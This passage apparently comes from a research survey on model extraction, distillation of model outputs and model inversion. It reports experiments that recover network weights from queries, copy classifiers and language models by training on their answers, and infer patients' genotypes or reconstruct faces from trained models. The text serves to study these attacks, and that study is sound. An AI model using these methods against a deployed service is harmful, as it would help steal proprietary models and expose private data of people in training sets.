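The new attack recovered a network with 100,480 parameters using about 3 million queries (2^21.5) in under an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 0.00000004. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues, tested on a network of the same size, produced a copy whose output differed by as much as 34. A copy can therefore choose the same label almost every time without being functionally equivalent. On a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, the new attack took about 370,000 queries (2^18.5), and the error was below one trillionth.

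These results depend on the strong assumptions that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can send any input, and receives the complete output, calculated with 64-bit numbers. Carlini and colleagues add that designers of secure inference often implicitly assume that predictions leak little information.

### Signs and depth

Carlini and colleagues still had to find each neuron's sign. In a layer that does not shrink the data enough, they could not change one neuron's input alone, so they had to try every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons, but 2^256 for 256 neurons, which is more than any computer could try.

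Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the search with a test they call the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point, the attacker nudges the input in the direction that affects the target neuron most, then in the opposite direction. The change passes through to the output on the side where the neuron is on, but ReLU blocks it on the other side, so the output usually changes less there. Other neurons also react and can mislead the attacker, who therefore takes a majority vote over 200 critical points.

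They applied it to a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories and has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, with about 1.25 million parameters. Each sign took about four minutes to recover, so a 256-core computer working on a whole layer at once would need about 32 minutes for all eight layers. They recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the rest of each weight.

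That assumption turned out to be the difficult part. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) combined recovering the weights and finding the signs in one program. In larger networks, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the running time, and recovering the weights took nearly all the rest. The program extracted a network with 16,721 parameters and two hidden layers in 98 minutes. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, however, 36 hours of work on the fourth layer recovered only 6 of its 16 neurons.

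Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found two reasons for this failure. In deep layers, the critical points often gave too few independent equations, so the solution was wrong. Critical points from layers beyond the target could also agree with one another and be mistaken for points from the target layer. After correcting both problems, they were the first to fully extract networks with eight hidden layers, although each layer had only eight neurons.

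Their largest complete extraction was of an image classifier with about 25,000 parameters, and it took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. The attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy was accurate to within 0.04% on only 73% of the input space. The two percentages differ so much because about 98% of the classifier's parameters are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover, while a single missing weight in a later layer can make the output inaccurate for many inputs.

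Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction in 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues. At that price, the 930 million queries would cost about $93,000. Each answer took a tenth of a second, so sending the queries one after another would take about three years. A hobbyist could train a network of this size on a laptop.

### Recovering weights from labels

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes but can trace the boundary between two labels. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. Suppose the small network above returned only "yes" or "no", depending on whether its output exceeds 30. The boundary follows the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4 while *u* is off, and turns at (4, 0) to follow 7*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 28 once *u* is on. The attacker finds the bend and measures the direction of the boundary on each side. In a network with many inputs,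 this narrows the neuron's possible weights to a small family, and further bends from the same neuron determine them up to scale and sign.

Yi Chen and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind in 2024, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2025, Carlini and other researchers presented one whose running time and number of queries grow only polynomially. Their demonstration took shortcuts that a real client could not, such as reading the network's internal state.

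Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, calculated how much time one of those shortcuts saved. For a network with 3,072 inputs, the 2025 method would take about 94 years to sort the bends by neuron for the first layer alone. Their method took 6.4 hours, though they too used internal information to find the bends. In an experiment that used only labels, they attacked a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the second layer with about 1.8 billion queries and 26 of the 64 neurons in the third with 4.9 billion, in both cases without recovering the signs.

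*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether the attack stays polynomial. One difficulty is that some neurons are on for almost every input, so the attacker rarely finds a point where they switch. A newer technique recovers these neurons' weights from bends in the next layer.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used this technique in the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. They also found a way to work out the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without new queries. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies chose the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs made of random numbers. This does not show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real images.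 *Normal Alignment* (2026) also improves sign recovery, and tested its method on images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

| Work | Network | What the client sees | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Decision tree, 318 leaves | Label and score | 29,609 queries | Perfect match on tested inputs |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | Scores or logits | 1.2 million queries | Same label on 99.98% of test images |
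| Carlini and colleagues | 2 hidden layers, 4,020 parameters | Full output | 370,000 queries | Error below one in a trillion |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | Full output | 3 million queries, under an hour | Error below 0.00000004 |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 hidden layers, 1.25 million parameters | Scores or logits | 32 minutes on 256 cores (projected) | Signs only |
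| Foerster and colleagues | 2 hidden layers, 16,721 parameters | Full output | 98 minutes | Whole network |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 hidden layers, 25,000 parameters | Full output | 930 million queries, 19.5 hours | Error within 0.04% on 73% of inputs |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Label | 4.9 billion queries for part of layer 3 | Two layers and part of a third, without signs |
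| Ito and colleagues | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label | No extra queries for signs | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |

### Other kinds of network

All these attacks on neural networks rely on corners. Carlini and colleagues thought the one assumption they could not drop was that the network uses ReLU or a close relative. PReLU, one such relative, multiplies negative numbers by a small trained factor instead of setting them to zero, so it still has a corner. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports recovering digit classifiers with one hidden layer and 31,481 to 39,351 parameters, using between 2.4 and 4.1 million queries. With 784 inputs, the refinement step failed for some neurons, which prevented the recovery of deeper layers.

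Most language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble ReLU with the corner rounded off. Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud presented an attack on networks with non-linear activations at the Crypto conference in August 2026. Others have since studied the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) covers the transformer's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

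Many of these blocks multiply a smooth function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum, so a single unit computes *g*(*a*) × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two sums. If the block has no biases, reversing the sign of every input turns *a* into −*a* and *b* into −*b*. GELU and SiLU both satisfy *g*(*a*) − *g*(−*a*) = *a*, so adding the outputs for an input and its negation gives exactly *a* × *b*. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses this kind of symmetry to recover weights.

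The word "isolated" in that title matters because the attacker feeds numbers straight into one block and reads its output, whereas the client of a language model sends text and sees only the output of dozens of layers. In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed both transformers and text inputs as open problems, and attacks on isolated blocks leave the problem of text inputs unsolved.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows a convolutional network's layout. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses all of a network's outputs at once instead of one at a time, and *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines calculating the weights with training on the model's answers. Kurian and Aysu proposed Train to Defend, a way to train networks to resist these attacks, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron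 Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack that defeats it.

### How far this is from commercial models

The experiments show that hiding a network's internal values does not, by itself, protect its weights. Attackers who saw only precise answers have recovered small trained networks almost perfectly. No comparable result exists for a large network. The largest network in the table to be extracted in full has about 100,000 parameters and a single hidden layer. Llama 3 8B, the small language model that *Cerium* runs under encryption, has 8 billion, about 80,000 times as many.

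Size is only one of the obstacles to recovering large models this way. Large models usually run on 16-bit or shorter numbers, and the rounding obscures the tiny changes in slope that the attacker has to measure. Chat services also take words as input, which a client cannot change by tiny amounts, and return words that are often chosen partly at random. These limits may not last, however. Attacks could not recover eight-layer networks until 2025, and label-only attacks went from exponential running time to a complete demonstration in two years.

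Secure inference can make parameter recovery easier or harder. A protocol like MiniONN that computes ReLU exactly keeps the corners, and it may return logits, which reveal them better than labels do. Replacing ReLU with a polynomial removes the corners, so the attacker would need a method for smooth functions. Both kinds of protocol normally round numbers more coarsely than the 64-bit arithmetic in these experiments. These are side effects of how the protocols compute, and the security proofs do not rely on them.

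Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks are practically impossible to recover in full. They constructed networks that return zero for almost every input, so an attacker has to find the rare exceptions by chance. With a hidden layer of only 30 neurons and ordinary 8-bit pixels, this can take around 2^80 queries. The result offers providers little protection, because a copy is just as useful to a thief if it lacks only behaviour that customers never encounter.

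An attacker who needs only an accurate copy of a model can train one with fewer queries than it would take to calculate the model's parameters. Jagielski and colleagues used about 140,000 queries to train a copy of a photograph classifier with millions of parameters, roughly as many as they needed to calculate the weights of their smallest digit-recognition network.

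## Laboratory experiments on copying a model by training on its answers

Attackers who calculate a model's parameters need very precise answers and, so far, a small network. Attackers can avoid both requirements by training their own model on the original's answers as if they were correct, much as the developer trained the original on labelled examples.

### The procedure

An attack of this kind has up to four steps.

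1. The attacker collects inputs, such as photographs or sentences.
2. They send the inputs to the service and record the outputs.
3. They train a model, the substitute, to give the same outputs for the same inputs.
4. They use the substitute to choose more informative inputs, such as ones it is unsure about, and return to step 2.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the last step reduces the total number of queries. Many attackers skip it and send all their inputs at once.

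Researchers call training one model on another's outputs distillation. The original is the teacher and the copy is the student. Developers often distil their own large models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and the attacker uses the same method without permission. When the service returns confidence scores, the attacker adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

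where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's score for category *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of scores are equal. Suppose a photograph of a husky gets 0.67 for husky, 0.24 for wolf and 0.09 for fox. A service that returns only the label gives the attacker the target 1, 0, 0. The scores also show how much this husky looks like a wolf, so each answer teaches the student more.

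Rounding a score to three decimals would ruin the slope measurements described in the previous section, but it hardly affects training a copy on the answers. Secure inference does not interfere with this training either, because the client still receives the answers.

### How much data the attacker needs

In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used all four steps against a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained through MetaMind, a company that hosted models online without revealing their parameters. They started with at most 150 images. After training a first substitute, they altered each image slightly in the direction that would most change the substitute's answer, sent the altered images to MetaMind and trained again on the larger collection. After 6,400 queries, the substitute still got about a fifth of the test digits wrong, but it was useful for attacking MetaMind's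 model, which misclassified 84% of the test images they altered to fool the substitute.

Knockoff Nets, which Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz published in 2019, copies image classifiers by training on their answers to random photographs. The targets classified everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and diabetic eye disease. Using up to 60,000 photographs from public collections, the copies kept between roughly 80% and 96% of the originals' accuracy, depending on the task. Random photographs work because a bird classifier scores every picture for every species, even a picture of a teapot, and the pattern of scores shows which shapes and colours it associates with which birds. The copy did not need the same architecture, or layout of layers, as the original.

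Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can copy a language model using inputs that make no sense. Their targets were built on BERT, a language model that Google had published and that developers trained further for particular tasks. The attackers also started from BERT, sent the targets strings of random words and trained their copies on the answers. One target, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, was right on 93.1% of test sentences, and its copy was right on 90.1%. Another target found the answer to a question in a paragraph and scored 90.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. A copy trained on random words scored 79.1, and one trained on real Wikipedia paragraphs scored 86.1. Each attack would have cost at most a few hundred dollars at commercial services' prices.

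In 2021 Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues presented an attack that starts with no inputs. A second network, the generator, invents images on which the student and the original are likely to disagree, and the student trains on the original's answers to them. To improve the generator, the attacker needs extra queries to find out how a small change in an image would change the original's answer. After 2 million queries, a copy of a classifier for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, reached 99% of the original's accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs in ten categories, a copy reached 92% of the original's accuracy after 20 million queries.

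Jagielski and colleagues studied an attacker who has suitable images but no labels. They queried the original model on a few hundred or a few thousand images and trained the student on its answers. With a technique called MixMatch, the student also trained on labels it predicted for the remaining images. The table gives the fidelity of the copies on test images.

| Images | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
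|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Queried images only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | With MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | With MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

On both datasets, 250 queries with MixMatch gave a better copy than 4,000 queries without it. The 250-query copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier classified 88.0% of test images correctly, which is 92% of the original's accuracy. Truong and colleagues, working without images, needed 80,000 times as many queries to reach the same proportion.

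This difference matters more when encryption slows each query. Gazelle needs 30 milliseconds per query for a small digit classifier, so 250 queries would take under eight seconds and 20 million about a week. A photograph classifier would take longer. Slow encryption therefore mainly hinders attackers who have no data of their own.

The unlabelled images given to MixMatch were the original model's own training images, which a real attacker might not have. Jagielski and colleagues also tried a more realistic case. The original had 193 million parameters and had learned from a billion Instagram photographs that the attacker could not see. The attacker had ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and ignored its labels. The original's top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct category is among the model's five most likely, was 97.2%.

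The best copy from queries on a tenth of the images scored 86.2%, while the same network trained in the same way on ImageNet's free labels scored 85.1%. With all 1.3 million images, the copy scored 94.3%, against 93.7% for the free labels. Using the original's answers instead of the free labels improved the score by only about one percentage point, so most of the copy's accuracy came from the images.

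Returning fewer scores did not protect the original model. With a tenth of the images and no extra techniques, the larger of two student networks reached 85.0% when the service returned only its top five scores and 84.8% when it returned all 1,000.

### Why two copies disagree

Training a network involves chance, because the parameters start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and graphics processors do not always round sums the same way. Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore cannot get a functionally equivalent copy by training alone.

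Suppose two attackers train copies on the same answers, and the copies disagree on 6 of every 100 inputs. At most one copy can match the original on each of those six, so the copies differ from the original on an average of at least 3 inputs in 100. The collected answers do not determine the labels for those six inputs, so the labels each copy gives them depend on chance.

To measure the effect, Jagielski and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and gave the attacker the original model's whole training set. They trained ten copies for each setting. In one setting, the copies had the same starting values and order of examples as the original, so the graphics processor was the only remaining source of variation. In another, both differed.

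| Inputs | Same start and order | Different start and order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Test images altered to fool the original | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even a copy trained on the same data, in the same order and from the same starting point, agreed with the original on only 93.7% of ordinary images. Agreement was highest on the most typical pictures of each kind of clothing.

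They conclude that an attacker with the exact training set could not get above about 93.4% on ordinary images. That limit is specific to this experiment, since their own copies of the house-number classifier reached 97.6%, and Tramèr and colleagues reached about 99% with copies of very small networks. Attackers can also send more queries than the original had training examples, and each further answer reduces the effect of chance on the copy.

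They also cite a theorem about deep networks with random weights. It proves that learning methods that use examples only through noisy averages, including the usual ways of training neural networks, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Commercial networks do not have random weights, so the theorem shows that some networks are hard to copy by training, but not that any particular product is.

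This limit matters little for theft but more for reconnaissance, because the copies agreed with the original least on unusual inputs. A rough copy can still be enough for reconnaissance, as the attack on MetaMind showed.

### What a language model's text teaches a student

When the target is a language model, the attacker collects prompts and replies and trains the student to produce the same replies, one token at a time. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers of the leading closed models usually return only a summary of the trace with the final answer, so experimenters have compared what students learn from full traces and from summaries.

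Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained student models on the summaries that leading commercial models return in place of full reasoning traces. The students still became noticeably more capable. Even a summary can include a method that works on other problems, which a bare final answer cannot.

A student trained on its teacher's full reasoning can still perform much worse than the teacher. In their main test, Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on the complete traces of an openly available teacher with 7 billion parameters. The teacher solved 87% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the student solved 57%. On MATH, a harder set, they solved 62% and 15%, respectively. Giving more weight to the most useful examples, a version of step 4 that needs no new queries, made almost no difference when the teacher's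 outputs were intact.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measures what written reasoning adds when the student is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions. It uses WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. A student trained on the teacher's actions and reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks, while one trained on the actions alone completed 33.6%. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered it to 26.8%. Partial reasoning was worse than none, possibly because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. A teacher with a larger allowance for thinking also produced a worse student, which completed 24.4% of the tasks. The paper attributes this to the teacher doing more of its reasoning out of sight and writing less of it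 down.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's student models

Anthropic and OpenAI have run similar comparisons on their own models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, describes the company's work against unauthorised copying of its Claude models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives the figures from the experiment. The teacher was Claude Opus 4.8, and the test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A student trained on the teacher's full reasoning solved 80.4% of them, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summaries of the reasoning.

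The student trained on full reasoning solved 402 problems, and the one trained on summaries solved 359. Full reasoning thus cut the number of failures from 141 to 98, or by about 30%. The choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although two training runs on the same data can also differ.

The source does not name the student model or give the amount of training data. Both matter, because a student that was already a strong programmer might have scored close to 71.8% without any help from Claude. This student scored 8.6 percentage points higher when trained on full reasoning than when trained on summaries. Measuring how much the summaries themselves helped would require the student's score before distillation.

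OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues for protecting exact reasoning traces on cybersecurity grounds. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, some from exact traces and others from high-level summaries. All then received light reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. The students trained on exact traces did better. O'Shei gives no scores and does not name the student model, so his account supports the direction of Anthropic's result but not its size.

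Both companies sell access to models and already withhold full traces, so they have an interest in showing that traces are valuable. Their result is consistent with that of the WebArena experiment, whose researchers had no such interest. However, that experiment compared full reasoning with no reasoning rather than with summaries.

### Training after distillation

A company that wants a strong model would keep training it after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker follows distillation with extensive reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

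The first experiments compared distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model tested, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation widened the range of problems a student model could solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

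If a student model solves a problem on 1 attempt in 20, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on that success, but it has nothing to reinforce if the student never solves the problem. Distillation therefore only has to get the student to succeed occasionally, and imperfect training material may be enough for that.

The main experiment supports this explanation. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model whose complete reasoning was available, and the student was again a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some students learned from the full traces and others from material derived from summaries and final answers. After distillation, the second group did worse, as in Anthropic's comparison. After reinforcement learning, the two groups did essentially equally well on the two harder sets of problems, and both did better than students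 that had skipped distillation. The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's comparison, in which the gap remained after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's students had only light reinforcement learning, and their tasks were programming and security instead of mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues used students of at most 3 billion parameters and did not attack the providers' most capable models. Nobody has published a test of whether the gap closes for a large student on long programming tasks, which are closer to what Anthropic measured.

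Anthropic's figures may have the same problem. Javaheri and colleagues list the company's August 2026 risk report among the evaluations that measured students immediately after distillation. If the October students also had no further training, 8.6 points would be an upper estimate of what a determined attacker loses by having only summaries.

A stronger teacher's own reasoning may not always be the best training material. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher, trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of Claude Fable 5 working as a programming agent. One copy got Claude's own reasoning, and the other got the same questions and answers with artificial reasoning written in the style of the Qwen family. The copy trained on artificial reasoning scored higher on two programming tests, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5%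 against 52.4% on MBPP+.

Wang suggests that a student learns more easily from a familiar style, but the evidence is weak. The gap on HumanEval+ is about four points, or six of its 164 problems. Wang trained each student once, and the score of the student with Claude's reasoning fell from 66% to 34% during training before it recovered, so a gap this small could easily be chance. Wang's work is also linked to a service that supplies the artificial reasoning.

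The choice of teacher made a larger difference. A student model trained on the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its family, solved only 47% of HumanEval+ and 25% of MBPP+. On three tests of general knowledge and reading that did not require written reasoning, all of Wang's student models scored within about 1.6 points of one another.

### From laboratory copies to commercial targets

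Experimental conditions can make copying look easier than it would be against a company's product. Jagielski and colleagues gave one attacker the original's own training images, and the attackers in Krishna's experiments started from the same language model as their targets. In both cases, part of the copy's agreement with the original comes from what the two already shared. The ImageNet experiment measured this effect by training a second network on labels obtained without querying the original, but few of the language-model experiments include an equivalent comparison.

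Shared data is harder to rule out for language models. Wang notes that Qwen3.5 is widely said to have learned from a large amount of Claude's output before its release. If so, the student's final score reflects that earlier training as well as the 5,000 examples. A student that had never seen the teacher's style might learn more slowly, or have more left to learn.

How much this weakens the results depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a thief naturally has data for the task they want the model to do, so giving the attacker suitable images is fair. A thief can also start from the best public model. An attacker doing reconnaissance on an unfamiliar product may not know what kind of data the model was trained on or all the categories it can return. The experiments with random photographs and generated images are closer to this situation, and they took far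 more queries.

Experiments on language models measure theft better than reconnaissance. They report accuracy, or how many problems the student solves, but seldom fidelity, or how closely its answers match the teacher's, partly because two models can give equally good answers in different words. A student that scores 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified may fail on different problems from its teacher, and it may behave quite differently on requests unrelated to programming.

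Some laboratory conditions make copying look harder than it would be for a large company. Academic teams cannot afford reinforcement learning on large student models, and Javaheri and colleagues trained student models far smaller than a rival developer would. Allouah and colleagues did not let their attacker send new queries after seeing the first results. Anthropic describes the real campaigns against its models as "covert, industrial-scale", and no published experiment has matched their budgets.

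## Experiments on model inversion

Model inversion targets the people whose records trained a model, whereas model extraction targets the model itself. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues started research on inversion with two studies. In 2014 they inferred a missing fact about a patient, and in 2015 they reconstructed the face of a person known only by name.

### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and the wrong one can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the difference comes from two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so researchers have trained models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details. They often keep the patient records private but publish the model.

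In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) inverted a dosing model to infer patients' genotypes. Their attacker knows a patient's actual dose and some background details, and can query the model. The attacker also knows how common each genotype is and how large the model's errors usually are, which publications often report.

The attack is an application of Bayes' rule:

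Pr(genotype | dose) ∝ Pr(genotype) × Pr(dose | model's prediction for that genotype)

Suppose one person in five carries a certain variant. A patient takes a dose of 3 units. Given the patient's other details, the model predicts 3 for a carrier and 5 for a non-carrier. Its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the probability density of an error *e* is proportional to exp(−*e*²/2).

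| | Variant | No variant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the dose | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model's prediction | 3 | 5 |
| Error, if the true dose is 3 | 0 | −2 |
| exp(−*e*²/2) | 1 | 0.135 |
| First row times fourth row | 0.200 | 0.108 |
| Probability after seeing the dose | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The last row shows each product divided by their sum, 0.308. Knowing the dose raises the probability that the patient carries the variant from 20% to 65%.

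The gain depends on the gap between the two predictions relative to the model's usual error. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the probability would rise only to 29%. If the patient's dose were 4, halfway between the predictions, the probability would stay at 20%.

When other details are also missing, the attacker tries every combination of their possible values, weights each by how common its values are and adds up the results for each genotype. VKORC1 has three forms in this dataset and CYP2C9 has six, so an attacker who lacks only the two genotypes needs 18 predictions. A client of a secure-inference service could get these through ordinary queries, and the provider could not see that the queries all described the same patient.

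Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on data from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, collected at 21 sites in nine countries. They trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients and kept 853 others for comparison. Always guessing the most common form of VKORC1 is correct for 36% of patients. The attack was correct for up to 58%, about five points below a model trained directly on the records to predict the gene.

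For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the model trained directly on the records did better than guessing the most common form, which is right 75% of the time. A linear model contains little information that helps predict this gene.

### Facts about a population and facts about its members

The calculation gives 65% whether or not the patient was in the training data. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in a 2016 blog post that attacks of this kind are ordinary statistical inference. On this view, the warfarin model shows a biological fact, that VKORC1 affects the dose.

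Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) made the same argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written during a dispute over census data. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that he is at higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, and some of them took place before he was born. Bun and colleagues wrote that to call this a privacy violation is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

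A patient suffers the same harm whether or not their record was in the training data. An insurer that infers their genotype from their dose has learned something private that it could not have learned without the model. The provider cannot prevent this by leaving the patient's record out of the training data or by encrypting the computation. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that where a model's usefulness conflicts with people's privacy in this way, restricting access to the model may be the best answer.

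The other reply is that the attack may work better on people in the training data than on everybody else. That difference can only come from their records. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* turns the comparison into a definition, published in 2017, which in simplified form is

advantage = Pr[correct guess | member] − Pr[correct guess | non-member]

A pure population inference has an advantage of zero, however accurate it is.

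The warfarin attack guessed VKORC1 correctly about three percentage points more often for patients in the training data than for the 853 others. The gap remained when the team divided the patients differently 100 times. The attack beat simple guessing by up to 22 points, so roughly 19 of those points could also be gained on people whose data was not used in training. McSherry's objection therefore applies to most of the result, but not all of it.

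Other models reveal much more about the people in their training data. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked decision trees on BigML, the prediction company whose trees Tramèr and colleagues later copied. One tree was trained on a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight, which had asked Americans how they like their steak and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The attacker knew a respondent's other answers and tried to infer the one about cheating.

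Of the 332 respondents, about 57 had answered yes. The black-box attack needed four queries per person and picked out 14 people, 12 of whom had answered yes. A stronger version also used the number of training records at each leaf, which BigML showed for trees whose owners allowed downloads. It picked out 12 people, all correctly.

The black-box attack did badly on a larger survey that asked 16,127 people whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Only 39% of the people it labeled as having said yes had done so, and it found 1% of everyone who had said yes.

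To compare people in the training data with people outside it, the team trained 100 trees of each kind on random halves of the data. Both attacks did far better on people in the training half, with precision (the share of accusations that were true) up to 70% higher. This is probably because a tree can keep splitting a few hundred respondents until a leaf describes only one or two of them, whereas a linear regression on 2,644 patients has only a few parameters to store information about them.

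Membership inference, as in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), exploits the same difference in a model's behaviour.

### Drawing a face from its score

An attacker can try every possible value of a gene with three forms, but a photograph has too many possible values for this, so the 2015 study used a gradual search instead.

The target was a classifier that names the person in a picture. It was trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people, from a dataset with ten of each. The attacker chooses a name and starts with a blank image. At each step they change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's score for that name, and they stop when the score is high enough or no longer improves.

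The team then hired people online to judge the reconstructions. Each judge saw a reconstructed face next to a line-up of five real photographs and could pick one or answer that the person was not there. The classifier had not trained on the photographs of the target used in the line-ups. For the simplest classifier, a softmax regression, the judges were right 75% of the time, and when the target was in the line-up they picked the right person up to 87% of the time. Random guessing among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time. Reconstructions from two deeper networks were blurrier, and the judges did worse on them.

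The attacker in these tests had white-box access, so they could read the classifier's parameters and calculate the best direction in which to change the image. A client with black-box access has to measure that direction by raising and lowering each pixel slightly and observing the score. The images had 10,304 pixels, so one step takes about 20,600 queries.

The black-box attack on the softmax regression needed only about six steps, or some 115,000 queries, and took about a minute on the team's own machine. The reconstructions looked the same as the white-box ones. A network with one hidden layer needed about 3,100 steps, or 64 million queries. At 70 milliseconds per query, that attack would have taken more than 50 days.

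At Gazelle's speed on small images, the 115,000 queries would take about an hour and the 64 million about three weeks.

McSherry's objection is weaker here because no general fact links a name to a face the way biology links warfarin doses to genes in everyone. The classifier can only have learned what a person looks like from that person's photographs, and it has no label for anyone who was not in its training data.

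### Searching only among realistic faces

The 2015 method fails on deep networks and colour photographs. Almost all arrangements of pixels look like static, and the classifier gives some of them a very high score. A search that can change every pixel usually ends at one of these instead of a face.

In 2020 Yuheng Zhang and colleagues published a solution, *The Secret Revealer*, which most later attacks build on. It has two stages.

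1. The attacker collects public photographs of other people, for instance from the web, and trains an image generator on them. The generator turns a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic face *G*(*z*).
2. The attacker searches for the list *z* whose face gets the highest score for the target's name.

In the second stage they look for the *z* that minimises

−score(*G*(*z*)) + *λ* × implausibility(*G*(*z*))

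A second network, the discriminator, measures the implausibility. It was trained during the first stage to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. The constant *λ* sets how much weight the implausibility gets. The attacker learns what faces look like in general from the public photographs, and needs the classifier only for what distinguishes this face.

Zhang and colleagues improved the rate of correct identifications by about 75% over earlier attacks on a face-recognition classifier. They also proved that more accurate models are more vulnerable to inversion, because the attacker exploits the strong connection between features and labels that an accurate model has to learn.

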